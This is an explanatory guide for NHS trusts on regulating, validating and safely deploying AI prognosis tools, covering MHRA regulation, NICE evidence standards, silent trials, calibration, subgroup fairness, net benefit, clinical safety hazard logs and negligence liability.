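Several of the Commission's recommendations would change the steps described above. One, quoted in Robinson (2026), *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, is that the MHRA review the Medical Devices Regulations and update them where necessary for software and AI. Another is that it consider regulating such products by function. This could help with a product that combines a note summariser, a bed forecast and an estimate of the risk of death, because each function could face rules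 suited to its risk. The Commission also wants a clearer definition of a device, a way to identify which version of a tool is in use, and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

For anyone buying a prognosis tool, the Commission's criticism of Class I matters most. Manufacturers place many AI products in that class by their own declaration, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. A trust offered a Class I tool that predicts death should assume that its class may rise and ask the supplier for the evidence that Class IIa would require.

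### Staged authorisation

The Commission's most novel proposal is *staged authorisation*, which the MHRA compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A new model would go into use early, under close supervision and tight limits, and receive fuller authorisation as evidence of its safety built up. Only hospitals that could show they were ready would take part.

Supervised use would suit some prognosis tools better than others. A hospital using a readmission tool would know each patient's outcome after 30 days, so a few months of supervised use would produce a lot of evidence. A tool that predicts five-year survival could remain under supervision for most of a decade. The studies would also need careful design, because staff would act on the predictions and so change the outcomes. One way to address this is to hide the score from staff for a randomly chosen group of patients.

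### What is law and what is still a plan

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This did not change the law, so a trust that buys a tool this winter still does so under the 2002 Regulations and their existing device classes.

| Subject | What applies now | What the government or MHRA plans |
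|---|---|---|
| Definition of a device | The 2002 Regulations, which do not list prognosis | An MHRA consultation in 2027 |
| Risk classes | The 1993 rules, with Class I by self-declaration | The same consultation |
| Early use under supervision | No general route of this kind | To "explore" staged authorisation, with no start date |
| Changes to a device after approval | Existing rules | Draft MHRA guidance, due by the end of December 2026 |
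| The other recommendations | No new legal duties | A roadmap with dates and responsibilities, due by spring 2027 |

Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists commitments that "include exploring new staged authorisation pathways", which falls short of promising to introduce one. It is therefore premature for suppliers to describe their products as eligible for staged authorisation.

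### Doubts about pace and capacity

New classes seem unlikely before 2028, because a consultation in 2027 would normally be followed by a government response, draft regulations and a parliamentary vote. That timetable looks slow for AI. Tallon told a parliamentary inquiry in June that his agency's methods are based on long development times, whereas AI develops much faster. The Royal College of Radiologists, which welcomed the report, urged the government and the MHRA to act on it without delay.

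The MHRA replies that some of the work has already started. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the agency opened the third phase of its testing programme, the AI Airlock, on the day of the response. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) quotes Denniston as saying that this put the Commission's approach "into action from day one". The reply is fair on monitoring, because the MHRA can improve much of its practice through guidance. But the changes that would affect a prognosis tool most, to the definition of a device or the classification rules, require legislation.

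Capacity may be the bigger problem. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to deploy and monitor AI. A roadmap can give trusts and boards new duties but not the staff to carry them out, and integrated care boards have been ordered to halve their staff.

CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article about the US FDA, argues that regulating AI throughout its life cycle favours large vendors who can afford the paperwork, and speeds up market concentration. A small British company or university spin-out would face similar costs. Staged authorisation might ease those costs if it let small suppliers earn money from supervised use before paying for full certification.

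### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock, which began in 2024, is the MHRA's *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which developers, regulators and NHS staff work through a regulatory problem using real products under supervision. Taking part is not approval, and a supplier that mentions the Airlock in its sales material still needs any certificate required for its device's class.

The five products in the first round included a prognosis tool, Lenus Stratify, which predicts severe outcomes for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. It is not a language model. Two others generated text. A Philips system drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report, and Automedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines.

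The main difficulty with tools like the last two is *hallucination*, when a model states something that its sources do not support. One scan can have many acceptable summaries, so testers cannot simply count wrong answers and need clinicians to judge which errors matter. A prognosis tool that returns only a numerical risk estimate avoids this difficulty, but if it also writes out its reasons, the manufacturer has to test those too.

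The third phase covers monitoring devices in use. Its results will inform MHRA guidance, so a trust with a working prognosis tool and good records has a reason to apply with its supplier.

### NICE's evidence standards and CaRi-Heart

A UKCA or CE mark means that a device has met the legal requirements for its stated purpose, but not that the NHS should pay for it. NICE's evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which has covered AI since 2022, is meant to help buyers decide whether to pay. It sorts products into tiers by what they do, and a tool that informs a patient's treatment falls into the top tier, where NICE expects the most evidence.

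The framework has 21 standards. Suppliers should, for example, describe the current care that the tool would change, show that it performs well and that its claimed benefits appear in real use, and estimate its effect on the budget. The readmission tool would be compared with whatever the hospital does now, perhaps LACE and a list of calls. Its supplier would have to show fewer readmissions, or the same number for less work, and a high AUROC would not be enough. NYUTron's live trial could not have shown such a benefit, because nobody acted on its predictions.

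NICE's evidence standards framework is voluntary, and a supplier that says it "meets the NICE standards" has usually assessed itself. NICE guidance on a named product is much stronger evidence, because an independent committee has examined the data.

According to reports in December 2026, NICE had recommended CaRi-Heart, a prognosis tool made by Caristo Diagnostics, a company that grew out of research at the University of Oxford. The tool, which does not use a language model, measures signs of inflammation in the fat around the heart's arteries on CT scans. It combines these with the build-up in the arteries and the patient's other risk factors to estimate their risk of dying from heart disease within eight years.

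CaRi-Heart had a CE mark years before this, but an earlier assessment for NICE, published in 2024, found only limited evidence, much of it at high risk of bias. In the same year the ORFAN study, some of whose authors had founded the company, reported on 40,091 people who had had these scans at eight UK hospitals. The researchers followed one group of 3,393 for a median of nearly eight years. They also gave clinicians the risk estimates for 744 patients, and the clinicians changed their treatment plans for 45% of them. This shows that doctors could act on the estimates, for example by prescribing a statin, but not that doing so saved lives.

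No language-model prognosis tool has evidence like this yet. A supplier could gather it faster than Caristo did by choosing an outcome that occurs within weeks, but it would have to keep the model unchanged for long enough to test it. If the supplier replaces its model every few months, the evidence may be for a version that hospitals can no longer buy.

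## Testing the tool locally before it is used

A certificate or a NICE recommendation is based on evidence from other hospitals' patients, and a tool that works well in one hospital can do badly in another. A trust therefore has to test the tool on its own patients, using the exact version it plans to deploy. It usually runs the tool on past records first, then on live data with the output hidden from staff. The trust can use the results to check how well the tool works for different groups of patients, set the threshold and decide whether to go ahead.

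### The Epic sepsis model

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that American hospitals commonly adopt tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without testing them locally. The best-known case is the first Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals switched on. Several NHS trusts also use Epic's record system. Epic's fact sheet gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

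University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported in 2021 that the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, according to figures Patient Safety Solutions took from the study.

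Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It relied on billing codes, which a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called "imprecise". The researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong in itself. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A readmission tool could have the same fault if it uses discharge notes that mention a booked return.

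In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, without the first version's faults and with the option of fine-tuning it on each hospital's records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

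### One tool at two hospitals

Suppose a supplier offers a readmission tool that flags anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. Its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 85%. Site A is a general hospital where 5% of patients have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Site B mostly does planned operations, and its rate is 2%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
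| Readmitted | 500 | 200 |
| True flags | 350 | 140 |
| False flags | 1,425 | 1,470 |
| Positive predictive value | 19.7% | 8.7% |

Nurses at B would make nearly as many calls as nurses at A but reach fewer than half as many of the people who will come back.

The calculation holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the tool moves to a new site, and often they don't. In the Epic study, MetroHealth in Cleveland had a sepsis rate of 1.8% and a positive predictive value of 20%. The University of Michigan had a higher sepsis rate, 4.1%, but a positive predictive value of only 13%. Michigan's patients were probably more complicated, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of those without sepsis, against 4% at MetroHealth. A low event rate lowers the positive predictive value, but the mix of patients can matter more. Site B therefore has to measure its own result rather than calculate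 it from site A's.

| Stage | What a trust can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | How well the tool ranks its patients and whether the risks are calibrated | Whether the data will arrive in time on a working ward |
| Silent trial | Whether the whole system works on live data, and how many flags to expect | Whether staff would act on a flag, or whether acting would help |
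| Subgroup checks | Whether the tool misses more people in one group than in another | Much about very small groups |
| Setting the threshold | Whether the flags are worth their cost under a stated trade-off | Which trade-off is right |

### Running the tool on past records

Site A's analysts would take last year's 10,000 discharges, rebuild each record as it stood when the doctor signed the note, and run the tool on it. This is quick because the hospital already knows which patients came back, but the analysts should check that outcome data first.

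In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (2026), Po, Huang and colleagues developed a readmission model on 2017 discharges from a Taiwanese hospital and tested it on 21,081 discharges from 2018. While revising the paper, they found that their readmission rate of 9.7% covered only days 15 to 30. The rate for all 30 days was 20.8%, and they had to rerun the whole analysis.

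The corrected model had an AUROC of 0.816, but much of this came from patients whose records described a planned admission or discharge, 74% of whom returned. When the team left these patients out and refitted the model, the AUROC fell to 0.726.

The analysts should also run the hospital's present method and a simple model that uses only coded data on the same records, so that the trust can tell whether it needs a language model. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for predicting which patients who went home from an emergency department would be admitted within nine days. At Weill Cornell in New York, a prompted language model reached an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.723 for the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt in Tennessee, the best language model reached 0.789, while logistic regression on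 coded data reached 0.799 with a tiny fraction of the computation. The two hospitals had to use different commercial models, so differences in their data may not fully explain the contrast.

Tests on past records are usually optimistic because every input is available. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes an American model for predicting death in hospital after surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.925 with 58 inputs, but the version that ran live had 32 inputs and reached 0.874. This was better than the standard grade anaesthetists give for a patient's fitness (0.814), but the model was only slightly better than the grade (0.111 against 0.103) on a measure that focuses on the rare deaths.

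### How many patients the test needs

To check calibration overall, the analysts divide the number of readmissions they observed by the number the tool expected, which is the sum of all the predicted risks. A ratio of 1 is ideal, but chance moves it up or down. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is about

√((1 − φ) / (Nφ))

where φ is the event rate and N is the number of patients. Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% range.

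At Site A, φ is 5%. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.138 and the range runs from about 0.76 to 1.31. A perfectly calibrated tool could therefore appear wrong by a quarter or more, and a badly calibrated one could pass. With 10,000 patients, the range is about 0.92 to 1.09, which is narrow enough to be useful.

The number of events matters more than the number of patients. Site B also has 10,000 patients, but only 200 readmissions, so its range is 0.87 to 1.15. It would need nearly 26,000 patients to match A's precision. The precision of sensitivity also depends on the number of events. If A tested only 1,000 patients, 50 would be readmitted, and a measured sensitivity of 70% could mean a true value anywhere from about 57% to 83%.

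Liu and colleagues' Vanderbilt sample had 10,000 visits but only 106 events. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether the language model and the simpler model performed equally well or the test was too small to show a difference. To get enough events, a small hospital can use several years of records or pool records with neighbouring hospitals, though older records may reflect care that has since changed.

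### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data but staff don't see its output. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they can't change the outcomes the trust uses to judge them.

Local testing can reveal failures that testing on the original data misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which babies with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

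The team first suspected the change in patients, who were younger than before, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a different file format. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial. A change in how the record system exports headings or line breaks could similarly reduce a language model's accuracy, and a test on old records would not reveal it.

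*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The models used the first day's records to predict whether a child with a heart condition would stay for one to three days or for longer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right for 88% of 302 past patients, and a clinical language model for 89%. The main live results, however, are for the random forest.

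From January to June 2024, the random forest ran silently on 1,052 admissions and classified 77.6% of them correctly. It identified 70% of short stays and 82% of long ones, down from 79% and 91% in the earlier test. Rigny and colleagues call these results consistent with that test, which understates a nine-point fall in both rates. The figures imply that about 63% of the live patients had long stays, compared with 73% of the past ones. The team did not establish why performance fell. One possible reason is that they assumed diagnosis codes in the past records were already there on the first day, which may not be true of every live admission.

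At Site A, a three-month silent trial would cover about 2,500 patients, of whom roughly 125 would come back within 30 days. The team would need to wait another 30 days after the trial for the last outcomes. The uncertainty range for the calibration ratio would be about 0.84 to 1.19, so the trial could detect only large errors in the predicted risks. It would mainly be useful for finding faults in the system and showing managers to expect about five flags a day.

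The team should also count patients who get no score. In the Epic study, up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site had no usable prediction, because the patients developed sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was ready. If 50 of A's 500 readmitted patients got no score because they went home before anyone signed their notes, the tool could find only 70% of the other 450. That is 315 of the 500, so its real sensitivity would be 63%.

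Suppliers will seldom have done this testing already. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 52 used only benchmarks or past records and nine involved real clinical use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, reports that there is no formal guidance on silent trials. A trust should therefore write its own protocol, with an end date and pass marks, before it sees any results.

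After a silent trial, a trust still needs an outcome trial, preferably randomised, to show that patients benefit, as *AI as an intervention* argues. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes an American health system that is doing both. The health system spent four months silently checking the fairness and calibration of a model that predicts opioid overdoses, and planned a trial that randomises primary care practices to different ways of using the model.

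### Extra checks for language models

**Reworded records.** A conventional model reads the same codes however staff phrase their notes, but a language model may give a different answer when the wording changes. Saukkoriipi and colleagues, who tested models on Finnish hospital records, list consistency across differently worded questions among the conditions for clinical use. Site A could have a clinician rewrite 200 discharge notes, keeping the facts the same but changing their order or replacing "SOB" with "short of breath". It should then report how many patients cross the threshold for the call list, because a change in predicted risk affects care only if it crosses that threshold, such as a change from 9% to 11% when the threshold is 10%.

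In *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities*, van Kessel, Carter and colleagues (2026) write that most evaluations collect a single answer to each question and so miss the variation between runs. They recommend repeating runs and deciding in advance how much variation is acceptable. Turning off random variation helps where the supplier allows it, but Zambrano Chaves and colleagues point out that reasoning models such as GPT-5.6-Sol don't offer that control. Site A could run every test record five times and count the patients who are flagged in some runs but not in others.

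Some tools write a summary or an explanation beside the risk, and this text can include invented facts. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the language model first summarised how ill each patient was, and the summary then fed into the prediction. About 24% of the summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contained at least one clinical fact, most often a condition, that an automatic check could not match to the record. A smaller open model did slightly better, at about 22%. At the higher rate, around 430 of Site A's 1,775 flags would come with an unsupported statement. The true figure could differ because no doctor reviewed the notes. A trust should have clinicians compare a sample of explanations with the records, and should switch the explanations off if they fail.

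A model can score well on a test because the test records were in its training data, which is a real possibility with public datasets. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues could not rule this out for their public cancer records, so they also used a private set that no outside model could have trained on. The prompted model did comparably well there, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for its high score.

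A general model is unlikely to have been trained on a trust's own notes, but a model that the trust has fine-tuned may well have been. If three of a patient's four admissions were in the training data, the fourth is not a fair test. The analysts should keep all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set, and test on a later period. They should also ask the supplier whether it has ever received data from the trust.

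### Checking subgroups

A tool can perform well overall but badly for some patients. Suppose 1,000 of Site A's patients go to care homes, and 100 of them are readmitted. The tool flags 45 of those 100, and 305 of the 400 readmitted patients who went elsewhere. Overall sensitivity is still 70%, but it is 45% for people going to care homes and 76% for the rest.

In the Taiwanese study, the AUROC was 0.825 for patients who went home but 0.539, barely better than chance, for those who went to another facility. It was also lower for people aged 65 or over (0.751) than for younger people (0.861), even though readmission services usually most want to help older people.

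A trust should choose which patient groups to compare before it looks at the results, because anyone who checks enough groups will find differences by chance. Age, sex, ethnicity, disability, deprivation and main language are sensible choices, along with the ward and where the patient is going next. Trusts in England, Scotland and Wales have a legal duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect people with characteristics such as age, race and disability. Suppliers' evidence may not show much about how a tool performs in these groups. Van Kessel and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved in the US, in which only 3.6% of the studies reported the patients' race or ethnicity and 1% gave any socioeconomic details.

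Subgroups in local tests can be small. Only 33 of the 302 children in Great Ormond Street's retrospective test set were Black. At Site A, the 45% sensitivity for care-home patients is based on 100 readmissions, so the true figure probably lies between 35% and 55%. The three-month silent trial would include only about 25 such readmissions, which would widen the range to roughly 25% to 65%. Past records are therefore better for subgroup checks, while the silent trial can show whether notes are missing more often for some groups.

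A tool can also treat two groups equally on one measure and unequally on another. If it had the same sensitivity (70%) and specificity (85%) for care-home patients and others, 34% of its flags would be correct among care-home patients but only 18% among the others, because care-home patients come back more often. When event rates differ, no realistic tool can equalise sensitivity, specificity and the proportion of flags that are correct. If the tool selects patients for helpful phone calls, the main harm is being left out, so sensitivity seems the right measure to compare. For a tool that might lead doctors to withhold treatment, false flags matter more.

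Site A could recalibrate the tool for care-home patients, use a lower threshold for them, or stop using it for them and let nurses choose whom to call. A threshold that varies by destination is fairly easy to defend, but one that varies by sex or ethnicity would need legal advice.

### Setting the threshold with net benefit

The right threshold depends on how many unnecessary calls the staff would accept in order to make one useful call. Net benefit puts this trade-off into a single number:

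net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true flags, FP the number of false flags and N the number of patients. The threshold risk, p, is the risk at which a call is only just worth making. If p is 10%, staff are willing to make nine unnecessary calls to reach one person who would have come back, so each false flag counts a ninth as much as a true one.

At Site A, the 1,425 false flags cancel out 158 of the 350 true ones, leaving 192 per 10,000 patients, a net benefit of about +0.019. At Site B, the 1,470 false flags cancel out 163, but there are only 140 true flags, so the net benefit is about −0.002. Calling nobody has a net benefit of zero, so Site B would do better without the tool. Its nurses would make more than ten unnecessary calls for each useful one, above their stated limit of nine.

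A tool has a positive net benefit whenever its positive predictive value is above p, so comparing those two numbers is a quicker way to reach the same result. The positive predictive value is 19.7% at site A, well above the 10% threshold, and 8.7% at site B, below it.

| Threshold risk, p | Unnecessary calls accepted per useful call | Net benefit at A | Net benefit at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +0.028 | +0.006 |
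| 10% | 9 | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.001 | −0.023 |

The table uses the same flags throughout and changes only the value that staff place on a useful call. At 5%, the tool is worth using even at B. Nurses, doctors and patients should agree on p before anyone sees these results, or they may be tempted to pick the value that makes the tool look good.

The tool's predictions are also too high for B's patients, which B might be able to fix. Everyone the tool flagged had a predicted risk above 10%, but only 8.7% of them were readmitted. If the tool assigns risks at B much as it does at A, it will predict about 470 readmissions where 200 happen, a ratio of actual to predicted readmissions of 0.43. B could recalibrate the tool on some of its records and test it again on others. Fewer patients would then have a predicted risk above 10%, and those who did would be worth calling.

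Doing better than calling nobody is a low standard, so the tool should also beat the present method. If LACE found 250 of A's readmissions with the same number of false flags, its net benefit would be +0.009, and the new tool's added benefit would be the difference between its net benefit and that figure.

Net benefit has a serious weakness because it counts every readmission found as equally useful. In New York, doctors reviewed NYUTron's correct flags for Jiang and colleagues and judged 27 of 61 unplanned readmissions preventable. If the same share applied at Site A, and Site A treated calls about the rest as wasted, its net benefit would drop from +0.019 to just below zero. That may be too harsh, since a call can help someone who still has to come back. Still, a positive net benefit on past records is a reason to run a trial of the calls but does not prove that they work.

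### Reporting the test

A trust needs to write up its test in enough detail for someone else to check it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the standard checklist. It has 27 items for studies that develop or test a prediction model, whatever the method, and replaces a 2015 version. To follow it, Site A would report where the 10,000 records came from, how the team defined a readmission, how it handled missing notes and how the tool performed, with ranges as well as single figures.

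TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, adapts the TRIPOD checklist for language models. It has 19 main items, and which ones apply depends on the type of study and the task. Researchers who follow it report details that a conventional model doesn't have, such as the exact model version and the prompts. Without these, a trust can't tell whether a supplier's published results apply to the product on sale.

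Both checklists are about complete reporting, so a poor tool can satisfy every item. They are most useful when buying a tool, because a trust can ask the supplier for a completed checklist and look for gaps, especially in calibration and subgroups. Liu and colleagues, for example, report that they did not test calibration or the effect of changes in the notes.

### Deciding

Site A's tool beats LACE and is calibrated overall, but works poorly for people going to care homes. The site could reasonably begin live use on a few wards, with nurses choosing which care-home patients to call. Ideally, it would test whether the calls help by randomising which patients the nurses call. Site B should not switch the tool on. It can recalibrate and retest the tool, or decide that a hospital with 200 readmissions a year has little to gain and use the money elsewhere.

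A trust may also find that its test is too small or too narrow to decide whether to use the tool. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) introduces PRISM, a language model that predicts outcomes partly by looking up similar past patients. The paper describes clinical use as premature until someone has checked how PRISM performs in subgroups, how well calibrated it is on different kinds of patients and how staff interpret the evidence it shows them. A trust with an inconclusive test should extend the silent trial, which costs little and puts no patient at risk from a wrong prediction.

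## Making the safety case and settling who is responsible

Even after successful tests, a trust has to record what could go wrong on its wards and what it has done about each risk. NHS England's clinical safety standards cover this work. The trust also needs to know who will be responsible if a patient is harmed, which depends mostly on the law of negligence.

### The two safety standards

DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use. Both are mandatory in England. They cover health IT whether or not it is a medical device, so a supplier that argues its readmission tool is administrative still has to follow DCB0129. A trust that builds its own tool has to follow both.

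The two standards require similar work. Each organisation writes a risk management plan and keeps a *hazard log*, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient and the control for each. It then writes a *clinical safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The supplier passes its safety case to the trust, which adds the hazards of its own wards and checks the supplier's assumptions. For example, if the supplier assumes that a nurse will compare the score with the notes, the trust has to find out whether nurses have time to do this.

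Each organisation must also appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, who approves the safety case. The officer has to be free to refuse approval, so reporting to the manager who promised the board a launch date is a bad sign.

The versions of both standards that the NHS has long used date from 2018, before hospitals were using language models, and NHS England has been reviewing them. A project team should take the current text from NHS England's website at the start, check for changes before going live, and record the version numbers in the safety case.

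The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are questions that NHS buyers put to suppliers about clinical safety, data protection, technical security, connection to other systems, and ease of use. The supplier fills in the form and attaches its DCB0129 documents, and the buyer judges the answers. No national body awards a DTAC pass, so a "DTAC compliant" badge on a website may only record the supplier's own opinion. The form also covers little about the quality of the predictions, so a trust needs its local test as well.

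### Three entries in the hazard log

The standards' guidance offers a five-step scale for severity, from minor to catastrophic, and another for likelihood, from very low to very high. "Major" severity includes the death of one patient, and "considerable" includes a severe injury from which the patient should soon recover. Likelihood refers to the harm rather than the fault, since a tool can be wrong every day but hurt someone only once a year. A grid combines severity and likelihood into a rating from 1 to 5. A trust can accept a 1 and usually a 2. It can accept a 3 only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and it must reduce a 4 or 5 before using the system.

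Here are three entries for the readmission tool at Site A, the invented hospital.

| | Wrong patient's notes | Falsely low risk | Persuasive but invented reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software merges the records of two women with the same name | Notes are missing or cut short, or the model is weak for this kind of patient | The model writes an explanation containing a fact that is not in the record |
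| Harm | A woman who needs a call doesn't get one, and her infection goes untreated | Nobody rings, and a complication gets worse at home | The nurse drops the call or asks about the wrong problem |
| Severity | Major | Major | Considerable |
| Likelihood before controls | Low | Medium | High |
| Rating before controls | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Control | Compare NHS number, name and date of birth in the note and the record, and withhold the score if they differ | Show no score if key inputs are missing, let nurses add anyone to the list, and review a sample of unflagged patients | Remove the written explanation and show sentences copied word for word from the notes |
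| Likelihood after controls | Very low | Low | Low |
| Remaining risk | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The identity check catches a merged record but not a note that a doctor typed into the wrong patient's file, because the note's header will match the file. The screen should therefore also show the note's date and ward, so that the nurse has a chance to notice something odd.

A falsely low risk score is the hardest hazard to reduce. Site A's tool misses 150 of the 500 patients who are readmitted each year. If 44% of those readmissions were preventable, as in the NYUTron review, a call might have prevented about 66 of them. LACE would miss 250 of the same 500, so patients overall are better off with the tool. But LACE would have caught some of the patients the tool misses, and the safety case has to cover them too. The controls make harm less likely, but the risk grid is too coarse for the rating to change.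 The officer then has to explain in writing why the trust can't do more. For instance, lowering the threshold would catch more patients, but that helps only while the nurses have time to ring them.

At the rate of unsupported statements that Liu and colleagues found, around 430 of Site A's flags a year could include an invented reason. Most would do no harm. The most harmful would be those that a nurse copies into the notes, where the next doctor or the next run of the model will treat them as true. Having the tool quote sentences from the patient's record prevents this, but a real sentence can still mislead if it is out of date. For example, "Wife gives him his tablets" may have been written last year, before she died.

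Another officer might reasonably score any of these entries a step higher or lower. The controls matter more than the ratings, and each one needs a named owner and evidence that it works. The team could test the identity check, for example, by feeding the tool 50 deliberately mismatched notes and counting how many still receive a score.

### Negligence

Suppose a man goes home with a predicted risk of 4%, nobody rings him, and he dies of sepsis nine days later. To win a negligence claim, his family would have to show that somebody owed him a duty of care, fell below the proper standard, and so caused his death.

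The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers the private law of England and Wales, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it does not bind the courts. Its main conclusion, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) summarises it, is that established principles can deal with harm from AI without a special law.

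Under the established Bolam test, a doctor or nurse is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted in the same way. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that the test still applies. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce found that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. No language-model prognosis tool is in routine use, so a doctor who doesn't use one today runs little risk of liability. That could change if NICE recommended one and most hospitals adopted it.

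A trust also has a *non-delegable duty* to its patients, meaning that it remains responsible for their care even if it pays somebody else to provide it. The taskforce used an NHS trust as an example, and Mills & Reeve explain that the trust could not escape a claim by blaming the developer, though it could ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

Causation may be the family's biggest difficulty. They have to show a more than 50% chance that a phone call would have saved him. If his case was typical of the unplanned readmissions in the NYUTron review, where doctors judged 44% preventable, the family would lose even if the trust had been plainly careless. They would need evidence specific to him, such as a fever that his wife would have mentioned on the phone. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement contains more about "material contribution" than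 the draft did. This test can help claimants when several causes combined and nobody can separate them.

### Claims against the maker

The taskforce thought a developer was more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. By that reasoning, the developer of a tool that shows a number to a nurse, who then decides, is less likely to be liable. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. A company that sells a prognosis tool built on such a model has a weaker defence, because it should foresee that the tool could miss a deterioration.

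Product liability could give the family an easier claim. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. But the Act dates from a time when most products were physical goods, and it is unclear whether AI systems count as products under it. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against complaints and claims, that this puts clinicians at risk of bearing all the legal responsibility for a defective system. A new EU directive settles the point for member states by covering software, and applies from 9 December 2026.

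| What went wrong | Whom the family would probably sue | Who may pay or answer in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse read that he had a fever but crossed him off the list because his score was low | The trust, as her employer | NHS indemnity pays, and she may have to answer to her regulator |
| The trust knew that the tool did badly for people like him and relied on it anyway | The trust | NHS indemnity pays |
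| The supplier changed the model without notice and halved everyone's predicted risk | The trust, and perhaps the supplier | The trust can seek a contribution from the supplier |
| A doctor pasted his notes into a public chatbot and trusted the answer | The trust | NHS indemnity pays, the doctor may have to answer to the regulator, and the chatbot's developer probably pays nothing |

The family would sue the trust in every row of the table, partly because it is the easiest defendant. It owed the man a duty, holds the records and can pay. The taskforce is probably right that the courts can resolve such claims, but whoever could have prevented the harm may not be the one that pays.

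### Indemnity and professional regulators

English trusts insure themselves against patients' claims through the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, run by the public body NHS Resolution. The other UK nations have their own arrangements. On 10 September 2026, the day the National Commission reported, NHS Resolution published guidance on how its schemes treat AI.

NHS Resolution says its indemnity schemes still cover an employee who uses AI in a way the trust has not approved, as long as the use is for the diagnosis, treatment or care of NHS patients in the course of their job. The schemes also cover trials that involve NHS patients' care. They will not pay to defend criminal charges if someone wilfully departed from the rules in a way that amounts to gross negligence. They also don't protect a professional's licence, which is one reason many doctors pay for separate membership of a defence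 organisation.

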